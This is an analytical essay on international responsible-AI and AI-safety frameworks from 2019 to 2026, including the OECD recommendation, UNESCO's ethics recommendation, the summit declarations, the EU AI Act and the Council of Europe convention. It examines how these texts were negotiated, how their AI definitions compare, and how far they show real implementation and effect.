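# International frameworks for responsible AI, and what they show about cooperation on AI safety

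## The frameworks and how to compare them

International frameworks for responsible AI are texts in which governments jointly set out how companies and public bodies should develop and use artificial intelligence. Most are not legally binding. The first was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, which now has 38 mostly wealthy member countries. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021. Within two years of generative AI reaching a mass public at the end of 2022, governments had produced summit declarations, a code of conduct for developers, a European law and a treaty. Regional groups also wrote their own texts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists declarations from the Nordic countries, southern Africa, the South American bloc MERCOSUR and the Organisation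 of Islamic Cooperation.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant efforts to govern AI, although a UN advisory body had by then counted hundreds of guides and principles.

### Why governments want common rules

The usual first reason given for international frameworks is that AI crosses borders. A company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access almost everywhere else, and a government that regulates alone reaches only part of this. The OECD's *AI principles* page states that "AI knows no borders." When UNESCO's members adopted their text, UN News (2021) reported that the agency was worried about gender and ethnic bias, threats to privacy, mass surveillance and unreliable AI in law enforcement. Much of this list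 does not strictly need an international response. A biased hiring tool harms applicants where the employer uses it, and the authorities there can act against the employer. The cross-border argument is much stronger when the harm itself crosses borders, as when someone uses a model built in one country to attack computers in another.

A second reason is that a company selling in many jurisdictions has to work out what each one demands. By January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The OECD's 2026 guidance for businesses on managing AI risks is partly a response to this problem. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's contact point for OECD business standards, presents the guidance as support for enterprises that operate under several countries' laws. The law firm White & Case, which tracks AI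 regulation around the world, judges that the principles of the OECD, the UN and the G7 should in theory have made national rules more consistent, but that in practice "this does not seem to have worked". That is perhaps unsurprising, since countries can write different laws under a principle general enough for all of them to accept.

Rivalry can also discourage states from adopting safety rules. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe observed in a 2026 report that control over AI technology, infrastructure and data has major strategic implications. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to require their developers to test new models before release. If both do, both accept some delay and neither loses ground, but if only one does, its rival moves ahead. Each may therefore choose to do nothing, even though both would prefer that everyone tested. White & Case's *AI Watch*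 notes that the OECD has called for cooperation on such competitive race dynamics.

An agreement has to do more to solve this last problem than the other two. Where companies want one set of rules, the main difficulty is choosing which set, because nobody gains much by leaving once most countries use it. In a race, a state can always gain something by leaving, so each state needs some assurance about what the others are doing. Natorski quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who hoped in 2019 that multilateral organisations would let participants "signal sincere commitment". But a signal reassures a rival only if an insincere state would lose a lot by sending it, and a state gives up very little by signing a text that creates no duties.

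Whatever the motives behind them, the frameworks have similar preambles. Natorski finds the same three ideas in texts from the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others: AI opens a new era, its arrival is inevitable, and it brings both opportunity and danger. Given those premises, doing nothing is never a sensible option. But the premises do not establish what anyone has to do, which depends on a text's legal form.

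### From declaration to regulation

A declaration is a statement that governments issue in their own names, usually at the end of a meeting. The OECD, which sorts its own instruments by legal force, says that declarations usually set general principles or long-term goals and "have a solemn character". The first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, produced a declaration of this kind. The UK government (2023), which hosted the summit, reported that 28 countries and the EU supported the declaration.

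Recommendations are more formal, because the governing body of an international organisation adopts them through its regular procedure, but they still create no legal duty. The OECD defines a recommendation as a political commitment, with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to carry it out. An adherent is a government that has formally accepted the recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. UNESCO's members deliberately chose the same form. According to the UNESCO document, they instructed the agency's head in 2019 to prepare a standard-setting text on AI ethics "in the form of a recommendation".

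A code of conduct differs mainly in that governments draft or endorse it for companies, which choose whether to follow it. The G7 produced one for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. According to the OECD, the G7 added a voluntary framework in February 2025 under which developers report on their practices. Declarations, recommendations and codes of conduct make up soft law, which are agreed texts that state expectations without creating legal duties.

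A treaty creates legal obligations only for the states that ratify it, and those states must usually pass or adapt national laws before it affects companies. A directly binding regulation doesn't need that step. The term comes from EU law, where a regulation applies to companies and individuals in every member state without a national law to implement it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only example in the field. The two forms can work together. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act.

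That convention also shows how long a treaty can take to become law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Signing shows support, and under the general law of treaties a signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. But a signatory agrees to be bound only later, when it ratifies, and in most democracies parliament has a say first. The EU signed on the opening day. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, twenty months after the signature.

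Even after the EU ratifies, the treaty does not bind it until the treaty enters into force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed one ratification, the EU's. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada had signed but not ratified.

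### The main frameworks, 2019 to 2026

| Year | Framework | Body | Participants | Legal force | Whom it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD | 47 adherents | Recommendation | Governments, and everyone who develops or operates AI |
| 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO | 193 member states at adoption | Recommendation | Member states |
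| 2023 | Hiroshima process code of conduct | G7 | The 7 member countries | Code of conduct | Organisations developing advanced AI |
| 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit, hosted by the UK government | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration | Participating governments |
| 2024 | Seoul Declaration | AI Seoul Summit (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Declaration | Participating governments |
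| 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | AI Seoul Summit (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Declaration | Participating governments |
| 2024 | AI Act | EU | 27 member states | Directly binding regulation | Those who sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU |
| 2024 | Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence | Council of Europe | 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), 1 ratification | Treaty, not in force in October 2026 | States that ratify, and the EU |
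| 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | The Assembly's 193 members | Declaration, annexed to a resolution | Member states |

The ITU report also lists separate texts on military AI. A Call to Action, from a process that the Netherlands and South Korea lead, and a Political Declaration, which the United States initiated, both date from February 2023. A Blueprint for Action followed in September 2024. The AI summits continued in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and each produced a declaration.

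The participant numbers measure different kinds of participation. UNESCO's 193 is the number of member states when its General Conference adopted the text, and no government had to sign it. The Council of Europe's 21 are governments that signed its treaty, though only one has ratified it. At Seoul, 10 countries backed the leaders' declaration and 27 backed the ministers' statement a day later, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Any reference to "the Seoul signatories" should therefore specify which document it means.

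The OECD's count of adherents also needs care. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) gives the starting number in its headline, and White & Case put the number at 46 by July 2021. The OECD's overview now gives 47, but Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) described Saudi Arabia as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which makes 48 with the 38 members. The difference of one is probably the EU, which the OECD's 2024 report counted separately from the adherents.

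The frameworks in this list tend to have either broad participation or legal force, but not both. The two texts backed by 193 states are voluntary, and the treaty has one ratification. There are exceptions. The G7 code has few participants and is also voluntary, and the AI Act binds 27 countries at once, though only because they already share a legislature and a court.

### Responsible AI and AI safety

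Most of the early texts were about responsible AI rather than catastrophe. Responsible AI is the broad aim that AI should be fair, transparent, accountable, secure and respectful of rights. UNESCO's members opposed social scoring and mass surveillance. The OECD's five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. The Council of Europe still presents its convention under the heading *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

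AI safety has the narrower aim of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. It mainly concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, and especially frontier AI, the most capable of these models at a given time. Bletchley was the first large gathering of governments on AI safety. The declaration, as Natorski quotes it, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

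The vocabulary does not separate the two aims cleanly. Safety was already an OECD principle in 2019, but there it means that a system should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk. That covers both faulty driving software and a model that helps someone make a weapon. The 2024 revision came closer to the newer concern by adding that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Conversely, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens by calling for AI that is safe and also "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Asking which systems and harms the drafters were worried about is a better guide than the title.

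This difference affects how agreements should be designed. If a bank's lending software discriminates, a regulator can find the pattern afterwards, order a correction and perhaps compensate the people it hurt, though this remedy is far from ideal. A severe enough harm may leave no chance to correct anything, so an agreement on AI safety has to change what developers do before release. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and they are based in only a few countries. Whether those countries join a safety agreement therefore matters more than how many governments join in total, and a long list of adherents to a responsible AI text is weak evidence that a safety agreement would hold.

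### Four measures of success

Governments tend to call a framework a success when many of them have joined it. Adoption is one measure of success, and the easiest to check, because it only requires counting members.

Implementation is what a government or company does at home to carry out the framework, such as passing a law, adopting a strategy, opening an office or setting up an internal procedure. The OECD has tried hardest to track it. Of the 1,020 initiatives in its database in January 2024, the 46 adherents and the EU had reported 850, or about 18 each, compared with about 7 for each of the other jurisdictions. The recommendation may not explain the difference, because the adherents are mostly rich countries with large administrations, which would presumably have written more AI policy in any case, and the database holds what governments choose to report. In February 2026 the OECD (2026)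 published an index to follow implementation more systematically. The index also measures national AI capabilities, so a country's overall score reflects more than how faithfully it has carried out the recommendation.

Compliance is whether a government or company does what it promised. A government can be out of compliance on the day it adopts a text. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that the members who agreed to reject AI for mass surveillance included countries known to practise it. Often, though, nobody can tell whether a government or company has complied, because the promise is too vague. The OECD's drafters qualified many of their provisions with "as appropriate" or "where feasible", so two reasonable people could disagree about whether the same company had met them.

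A framework's effect is the change in conduct that would not have happened without it. This is ultimately what one wants to know, but nobody can observe it directly, because that would require comparing conduct with a world without the framework. The best available evidence is usually indirect: whether conduct changed soon after adoption, whether it changed more among participants than among similar outsiders, and whether decision-makers cite the framework as their reason and had no other.

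An invented example shows how much the first measure can differ from the last. Forty governments meet, and all of them sign a declaration that developers should test frontier models, before release, for the ability to help make biological weapons. Adoption is therefore complete. Within a year, thirty have written the commitment into their national AI strategies. This is a respectable rate of implementation, but only four of the thirty have a frontier developer on their territory, so the step requires nothing of the other twenty-six. Ten companies build such models, and nine of them run the tests that year, so compliance is 90 percent. The host government announces this figure at the next meeting.

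But eight of the nine were already running the tests before the governments met, and the ninth began because a large customer insisted. The tenth had never tested and still does not. The declaration therefore had no effect on testing, but no one could tell that from the figures the host announced. To find out, someone would have had to ask the ten companies what they were doing the year before.

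## Agreeing on principles and a definition: the OECD recommendation

Governments that want an agreement on AI can start with broad principles, such as fairness and accountability, or go straight to particular duties, such as testing a model before release. Principles are much easier to agree on, and later laws can borrow their vocabulary. In 2019 the technology policy blog Project DisCo cited the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines as an encouraging precedent, because they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia even though OECD recommendations are not legally binding. The argument against starting with principles is that almost any conduct can fit a broad enough one, so years later nobody can tell whether the agreement achieved anything.

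The OECD started with principles and has since published three reviews of what governments did with them, so its recommendation is a fairly good test of starting that way.

### Drafting the principles

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to set up an expert group, which had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's conclusions into a draft recommendation, approved it at a special meeting in March, and sent it to the OECD's Council, which adopted it on 22 May 2019. "Every word was scrutinised," a US official said in Science|Business' *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development*.

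Even so, the process took little more than eight months from the experts' first meeting. It presumably helped that the committee already existed, that most of the governments had similar economies, and that none needed its parliament's consent. The OECD counted 42 countries as adherents on the first day: its 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

The first half of the recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

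1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. Those who build or run it should respect the law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy, and should keep people able to oversee it.
3. They should be open about their systems. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the output.
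4. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
5. The people and organisations responsible should answer for how a system works, keep records that allow others to trace its decisions, and manage its risks continuously.

The second half contains five recommendations for governments. Governments should invest in research and open datasets. They should build up the data, computing power and networks that AI needs. They should adapt their rules and let developers test systems in controlled settings. They should train people to use AI and support workers who lose their jobs to it. They should also cooperate with each other, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

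A government that only wanted a strong AI industry would do much of what this second half recommends anyway. That made the recommendation easier to accept, but it also makes its influence harder to detect.

### How the G20 took the principles over

Less than three weeks after the adoption, ministers from the G20, the group of large economies, met in Japan to discuss trade and the digital economy. AI was on a G20 agenda for the first time, and The Japan Times (2019) reported that attention centred on whether the ministers could agree on the OECD's principles. China, Russia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not accepted them.

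The ministers solved the problem by giving the principles a new title. They committed themselves to "G20 AI Principles", which the G20 statement describes as non-binding and "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI". An earlier draft had "based on" instead of "drawn from". According to Science|Business, the drafters changed the wording because members outside the OECD, including China and Russia, did not want to seem to endorse an OECD statement. The G20's leaders, including Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month.

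A new title and two changed words brought in six more countries. This approach is useful for anyone drafting an agreement, because a small group can write a text quickly and a larger group can then adopt it under its own name without having to join the body that wrote it.

It is less clear what those six accepted. The OECD's second principle includes respect for democratic values, and the governments of China and Russia are unlikely to have meant the same thing by this as Canada's. In a later statement published by Eye of Riyadh, G20 digital ministers each promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", a promise that is hard to break because each government sets its own priorities.

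G20 members still agree easily on general wording. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that all members had backed principles, written under US leadership, that favour using existing regulators for AI over creating new ones. Major differences over oversight and safety remained.

### One definition in three texts

The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread further into law than its principles have. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives". This definition fitted generative AI badly, because a chatbot's essay is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, and nobody writes down all the objectives that a model learns in training.

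In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system. It added "content" to the list of outputs, allowed objectives to be explicit or implicit, and acknowledged that some systems keep changing after deployment. It gave more weight to the input, from people or machines, that a system uses to infer what to produce. It also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly to match other international texts.

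The OECD made this change ahead of its general review because it saw a "window of opportunity". The timing probably had to do with the EU, whose negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later, and the Council of Europe, which was finishing its convention. The OECD (2024) soon reported that both had adopted the updated definition, and a comparison of the three texts largely supports this.

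| Element | OECD recommendation, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Same | Same |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Same | Same |
| How it works | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same | Same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same | Same |
| Surroundings | Outputs "can influence" physical or virtual environments | Same | Outputs "may influence" them |
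| Autonomy | Separate sentence: systems vary | In the main sentence: "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Separate sentence, as in the OECD text |
| Change after deployment | Separate sentence: systems vary | In the main sentence: a system "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Separate sentence, as in the OECD text |

The convention copies almost all of the OECD's definition. The EU's definition moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence, using the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD's 2019 version.

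This difference in wording could matter in court. In the OECD text, the remark that systems vary in autonomy is only a description, so it excludes no system. In the AI Act, a lawyer can read it as a condition, so that a program with no autonomy falls outside the law. Adaptiveness is not such a condition, because a system only "may" show it. The EU's legislators also wrote in the preamble that the term "AI system" should not cover software that merely executes rules written entirely by people. A simple payroll program might therefore raise different arguments under the three texts, though most disputes would probably depend on the meaning of "infers", a word all three share.

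According to the OECD, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition. A shared definition saves work for companies that operate under several laws, and a government gives up almost nothing by using it, since it can still decide what its laws require of the systems the definition covers.

The same breadth limits the definition's use for AI safety. A spam filter and a frontier model are both AI systems under the definition, and the EU had to add a separate category for general-purpose models. A safety agreement would likewise need a threshold that covers only the few models its drafters are worried about. That threshold would be much harder to negotiate than the definition, because it would determine which companies have duties.

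### The 2024 revision and a larger membership

In May 2024 the OECD revised the principles themselves. Besides adding the provision on overriding or shutting down a harmful system, it extended them to cover misinformation, deliberate misuse and uses the developer never intended. It clarified what information developers should disclose and explicitly mentioned environmental sustainability. It also moved record-keeping and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because both apply to every kind of risk.

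The safety amendment came partly from the debate about people losing control of AI systems, which the OECD cited in its review. But the review found the recommendation "fit for purpose overall", and most of the changes were additions.

The timetable for future reviews looks too slow. The OECD's committee must report again within five years of the revision, and at least every ten years after that. Generative AI arrived during the first five-year period, and the OECD had to change its definition before it had finished the review.

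Few countries have adhered to the recommendation since the original 42. Those included Colombia and Costa Rica, which have since joined the OECD itself. By the end of 2023, Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had also adhered, but China, India and Russia had not. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, bringing the total to 48, including the EU.

The OECD has also brought in more countries through the Global Partnership on AI. Canada and France founded the partnership to carry out research and pilot projects, and the OECD hosted it from its launch in June 2020. In July 2024 the two organisations combined their work on AI. According to the OECD, the enlarged partnership brought together the OECD's members, the EU, Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries.

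The merger gave India a seat in the OECD's work on AI, although India was not among the adherents listed in 2023. A government may also want a seat for its own sake. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* presented membership as a source of direct influence over international policies and standards. An agreement that offers its members influence gives governments a reason to join that principles alone do not.

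### What agreement in wording hides

Researchers have tried to measure how far the many sets of AI principles agree. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents from public bodies, companies and other organisations and coded the principles in each by hand. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and justice or fairness in 68, followed by avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84.

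A year later, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Jessica Fjeld and four colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents. They sorted the contents into eight themes and found fairness and non-discrimination in every document.

The two results differ partly because of their samples and partly because of how broad their categories are. With broad enough categories, one can find consensus in almost any set of documents. Fjeld's fairness theme, for example, combined six principles, including representative data and inclusive design, so documents with quite different concerns could count towards it.

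In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 documents, all from international bodies, published between 2018 and 2025 by EU institutions, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six by hand and identified 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team also used software to group the sentences in all 13 documents by topic. This produced 100 topics for the EU documents and 58 for the others, with 26 in common.

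That overlap is much smaller than the earlier studies suggest, but the numbers need some care because eight of the 13 documents come from the EU. The paper is also inconsistent about which documents were coded by hand. The set includes a UN report according to the text, but the Council of Europe convention according to a table.

A more basic problem is that these documents are not independent. The sample includes the OECD recommendation, the G20 statement that took over its principles, and the AI Act and the convention, which share the OECD's definition. Some of the overlap therefore comes from copying, which is good evidence of the OECD's influence but poor evidence that several bodies reached the same answer independently.

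The same words can hide disagreement. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a pattern of "same terminology, different values", and give "trustworthy" and "human-centric" as examples. "Fairness" is perhaps the clearest case. Jobin and her colleagues found that some documents used it to mean removing bias, while others used it to mean diversity or a right to appeal against decisions.

The disagreement remains even when everyone is talking about bias. Imagine a bank that uses AI to choose between 200 loan applicants, 100 from each of two ethnic groups. In the first group 60 people would repay, and in the second 30 would. Suppose the software correctly predicts who would repay, and the bank lends to those 90 people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to, which is fair by one common standard. But the bank has approved 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other,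 which is unfair by a standard of equal approval rates. To split the 90 loans equally between the groups, the bank would have to turn away 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who would not.

One country could require the first standard and another the second, and both could correctly cite the OECD's principle. The recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not fairness. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post on the 2024 revision, explains that the organisation avoided the word "ethics" because its meaning depends on values that differ between cultures, and preferred more specific terms such as fairness. But the meaning of fairness seems to depend on those values just as much.

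Shared wording still gives negotiators a list of subjects they need not argue about including, and it gives companies and citizens a phrase to hold a government to. But a safety agreement that only required "adequate testing" would leave the same gap. To close it, the drafters would have to state which tests to run, on which models, and what result to require.

### Checking what governments did

Since 2020 the OECD has tracked implementation mainly through a survey. Twice a year it invites an official contact in each participating country to report new AI policies in a standard format, and the answers go into a public database. The database now draws on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

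The three reviews rely heavily on material of this kind. The first, in 2021, covered only the five recommendations to governments and used expert meetings and a database the OECD shared with the European Commission. The second, in 2023, gave examples for all ten principles and recommendations, drawn from what countries had reported by May of that year. The third, in 2024, went to the OECD's Council and added a questionnaire about difficulties.

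Its findings were favourable. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 adherents had one and three more were preparing one. On one principle after another, the reviewers concluded that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents".

Officials who fill in such a survey have much more reason to report a new strategy than to report that a ministry ignored the principles. The questionnaire could have corrected for this, but few governments seem to have answered all of it. The OECD's chart of the main opportunities from advanced AI is based on 17 respondents, and its chart of the main risks on seven, though there were 46 adherents at the time.

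Some governments, however, admitted that they lacked expertise and money, and that the principles were so general that they were hard to turn into practical measures. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against the risks of frontier AI. Some recommended new mechanisms for monitoring and reporting progress, which suggests that they did not think the survey was enough.

The OECD has responded mainly with practical help, including due diligence guidance for companies and a toolkit for governments. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes the toolkit as a way to turn principles into policies that suit each country. The OECD's new index is of limited use for monitoring. It is built around the five policy recommendations, so none of its five components corresponds to safety or accountability. It covers only OECD members for now, and the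 OECD warns that it is not an absolute measure of implementation.

Outsiders can provide a check. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, for example, has rated countries' AI policies since 2021 and covered 75 countries in its 2022 edition. Independent raters have less reason to flatter a government, although they may know less about what happens inside its ministries.

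Better reporting would still not show whether the principles led to the policies, since a policy can match a principle without resulting from it. The OECD lists a French law on the algorithms that public bodies use as an example of transparency in practice, but France passed that law in 2016, three years before the recommendation existed. The reviewers also mention Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing under the principle on inclusive growth and well-being, though Portugal would surely have wanted to stop illegal fishing anyway.

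The evidence is somewhat better where governments cite the OECD. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national strategies draw on the principles, and Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for their public sectors. But officials may cite a respected text to support a policy the government has already chosen. Governments that care about AI policy are also more likely to adhere to the principles. Middle East AI News noted that Saudi Arabia had already invested heavily in AI ethics and governance by the time it joined the Global Partnership.

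A more useful survey would ask when work on each policy began and what the government changed after it adhered to the recommendation. Readers should be suspicious of a review in which every member makes progress on every principle.

The strongest evidence that the recommendation had an effect is the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it defined AI as software built with techniques from a list, such as machine learning and statistical methods. The final law drops the list and follows the OECD's wording, and its preamble gives close alignment with the work of international organisations as a reason. But this is an effect on the wording of a law, and the reviews tracked only government policy, so neither can show whether any developer built a safer system because of the recommendation.

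## Including every country: UNESCO and the United Nations

Forty-two governments initially accepted the OECD recommendation. About 150 others had not, and most of them had no part in writing it. Anyone designing an agreement on AI has to decide whether this matters. A small group can settle a text quickly and hope that others adopt it, as the G20 did with the OECD's principles. The alternative is to negotiate in a body where every state has a seat.

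### The case for each

The usual argument for a small group is that it can agree faster, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose each government has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular clause unacceptable, and the clause needs everyone's consent. The chance that all of them accept it is about 90 percent with ten governments, but only 14 percent with 193. Agreement is more likely than this in real negotiations, because states take positions in blocs and trade one clause for another. Still, drafters who need the consent of all 193 governments learn to leave out anything that even one might reject.

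For AI safety, it also matters which countries have the computing power. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). An agreement that included every country except those two would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

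The case for a universal body usually begins with fairness. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) complains that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* cites a World Economic Forum count of 118 countries that are not party to any significant international initiative on AI governance. That count must not include UNESCO's recommendation, but it shows roughly how many governments the smaller groups leave out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, many of the states that wanted the UN involved value it for its legitimacy as the only platform open to every country.

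Legitimacy also helps with enforcement. Suppose five governments require their developers to test frontier models, and one developer then trains its next model in a sixth country. The five now need that country's help, but its government has little reason to enforce a rule it had no part in writing.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, uses the history of other international regimes to examine whether one central institution should govern AI or many bodies should share the work. They argued that a central body has more political weight and saves governments the cost of attending many separate forums, which matters most to small states. But it may be slow and brittle, and it may have to accept shallow commitments to get broad membership. They thought a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could do good,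 but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation.

Writers disagree about what role the UN should play in governing AI. The National Taxpayers Union's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that AI's problems differ too much between fields for a single global agency to handle them well. LaForge (2024), in *The U.N. Is Still the Best Forum to Tackle AI Governance*, accepts that the UN has weaknesses but sees it as the right body to lead while AI nationalism threatens cooperation. A speaker at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested a more modest role, in which the UN would coordinate existing institutions as a conductor does an orchestra.

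Even that would take some work, because the UN is itself fragmented. In the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official counts 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN entities. Only 87 initiatives involved more than one entity.

### How UNESCO got 193 members to agree

UNESCO is the best test so far of an approach that includes every country. In March 2020 its director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all regions, who wrote a first draft by May. They revised it after a public consultation that summer, and governments received the revised draft in September. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, sent written comments.

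Government negotiators first met online for five days in April 2021 and got through only a small part of the text. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, kept the negotiations on schedule. The governments agreed to discuss only amendments that were highly important to them, concerned the substance of the text and preserved its effectiveness. In informal talks, 130 experts from 70 countries then spent more than 40 hours over 12 days working through over 300 amendments. Many delegates withdrew amendments that nobody else supported. In June the formal meeting approved most of the paragraphs one by one.

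UNESCO's General Conference adopted the recommendation in November 2021, 20 months after the director-general appointed the experts. The OECD adopted its own recommendation about eight months after its experts first met. Universal membership therefore added roughly a year, much less than one would expect from the number of countries that had to agree.

The main reason is probably that no government had a veto. UNESCO's constitution allows a simple majority to adopt a recommendation, so a lone objector who forced a vote would have lost it. The chair gave objectors a better option, which was to have their concerns noted in the final report. Russia and Iran used this repeatedly. Both wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights", and the other members refused. Iran wanted language against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, and got the words "including through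 multilateralism" in the preamble instead. Russia was uncomfortable with the term "gender diversity", which stayed in.

Richer states also had complaints. Singapore warned that a sentence on sharing code or datasets might compromise cybersecurity because the sentence did not specify who should receive them. Japan did not want to close the debate on whether an AI system could ever have legal personality.

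Russia lost most of its arguments about content, but it got "on a voluntary basis" inserted in the clause that asks governments to apply the recommendation. It also complained that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. The others replied that they had already limited UNESCO's work to "interested Member States". A government could therefore accept a text with many paragraphs it disliked, because it could decide which of them to apply and whether UNESCO would evaluate what it had done.

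Experts from 102 member states took part in the formal meetings to negotiate the text, so nearly half of UNESCO's members accepted it without being represented there. Still, far more countries participated than at the OECD. The United States, which was not a member of UNESCO at the time, attended as an observer.

### What the recommendation adds

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published version of the 2021 text, has 11 chapters on policy areas such as data, health, culture and the labour market. It covers much of the same ground as the OECD's principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability. The OECD settled on one definition of AI, but UNESCO's members instead described the features that mattered to them, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology.

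Some of the additions clearly come from the variety of people involved. The members wrote that the most technologically advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced, so that poorer countries can share in the benefits. One paragraph describes every person as part of a greater whole. When the United Kingdom asked where this idea came from, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through other people.

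The chapter on culture encourages governments to use AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages. The chapter on gender asks them to set aside public money for schemes that support women and girls. The chapter on the environment says that everyone involved in AI should reduce its environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. The OECD did not explicitly mention environmental sustainability in its AI Principles until it revised them in 2024.

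UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence says less about AI safety. Member states agreed that people should make the final decision when an outcome is irreversible or a matter of life and death, and that governments should not give AI systems legal personality. The paragraph on safety and security is very short, and the only measure it proposes is better access to good training data, with privacy protection. That might make a medical system more accurate, but it would do little to stop someone from using a frontier model to design a weapon.

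The boldest sentence, on surveillance, is "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Inter Press Service noted at the time that some of the governments that accepted it were known to practise mass surveillance. The final report records concerns from at least seven governments on other points, but none on this sentence.

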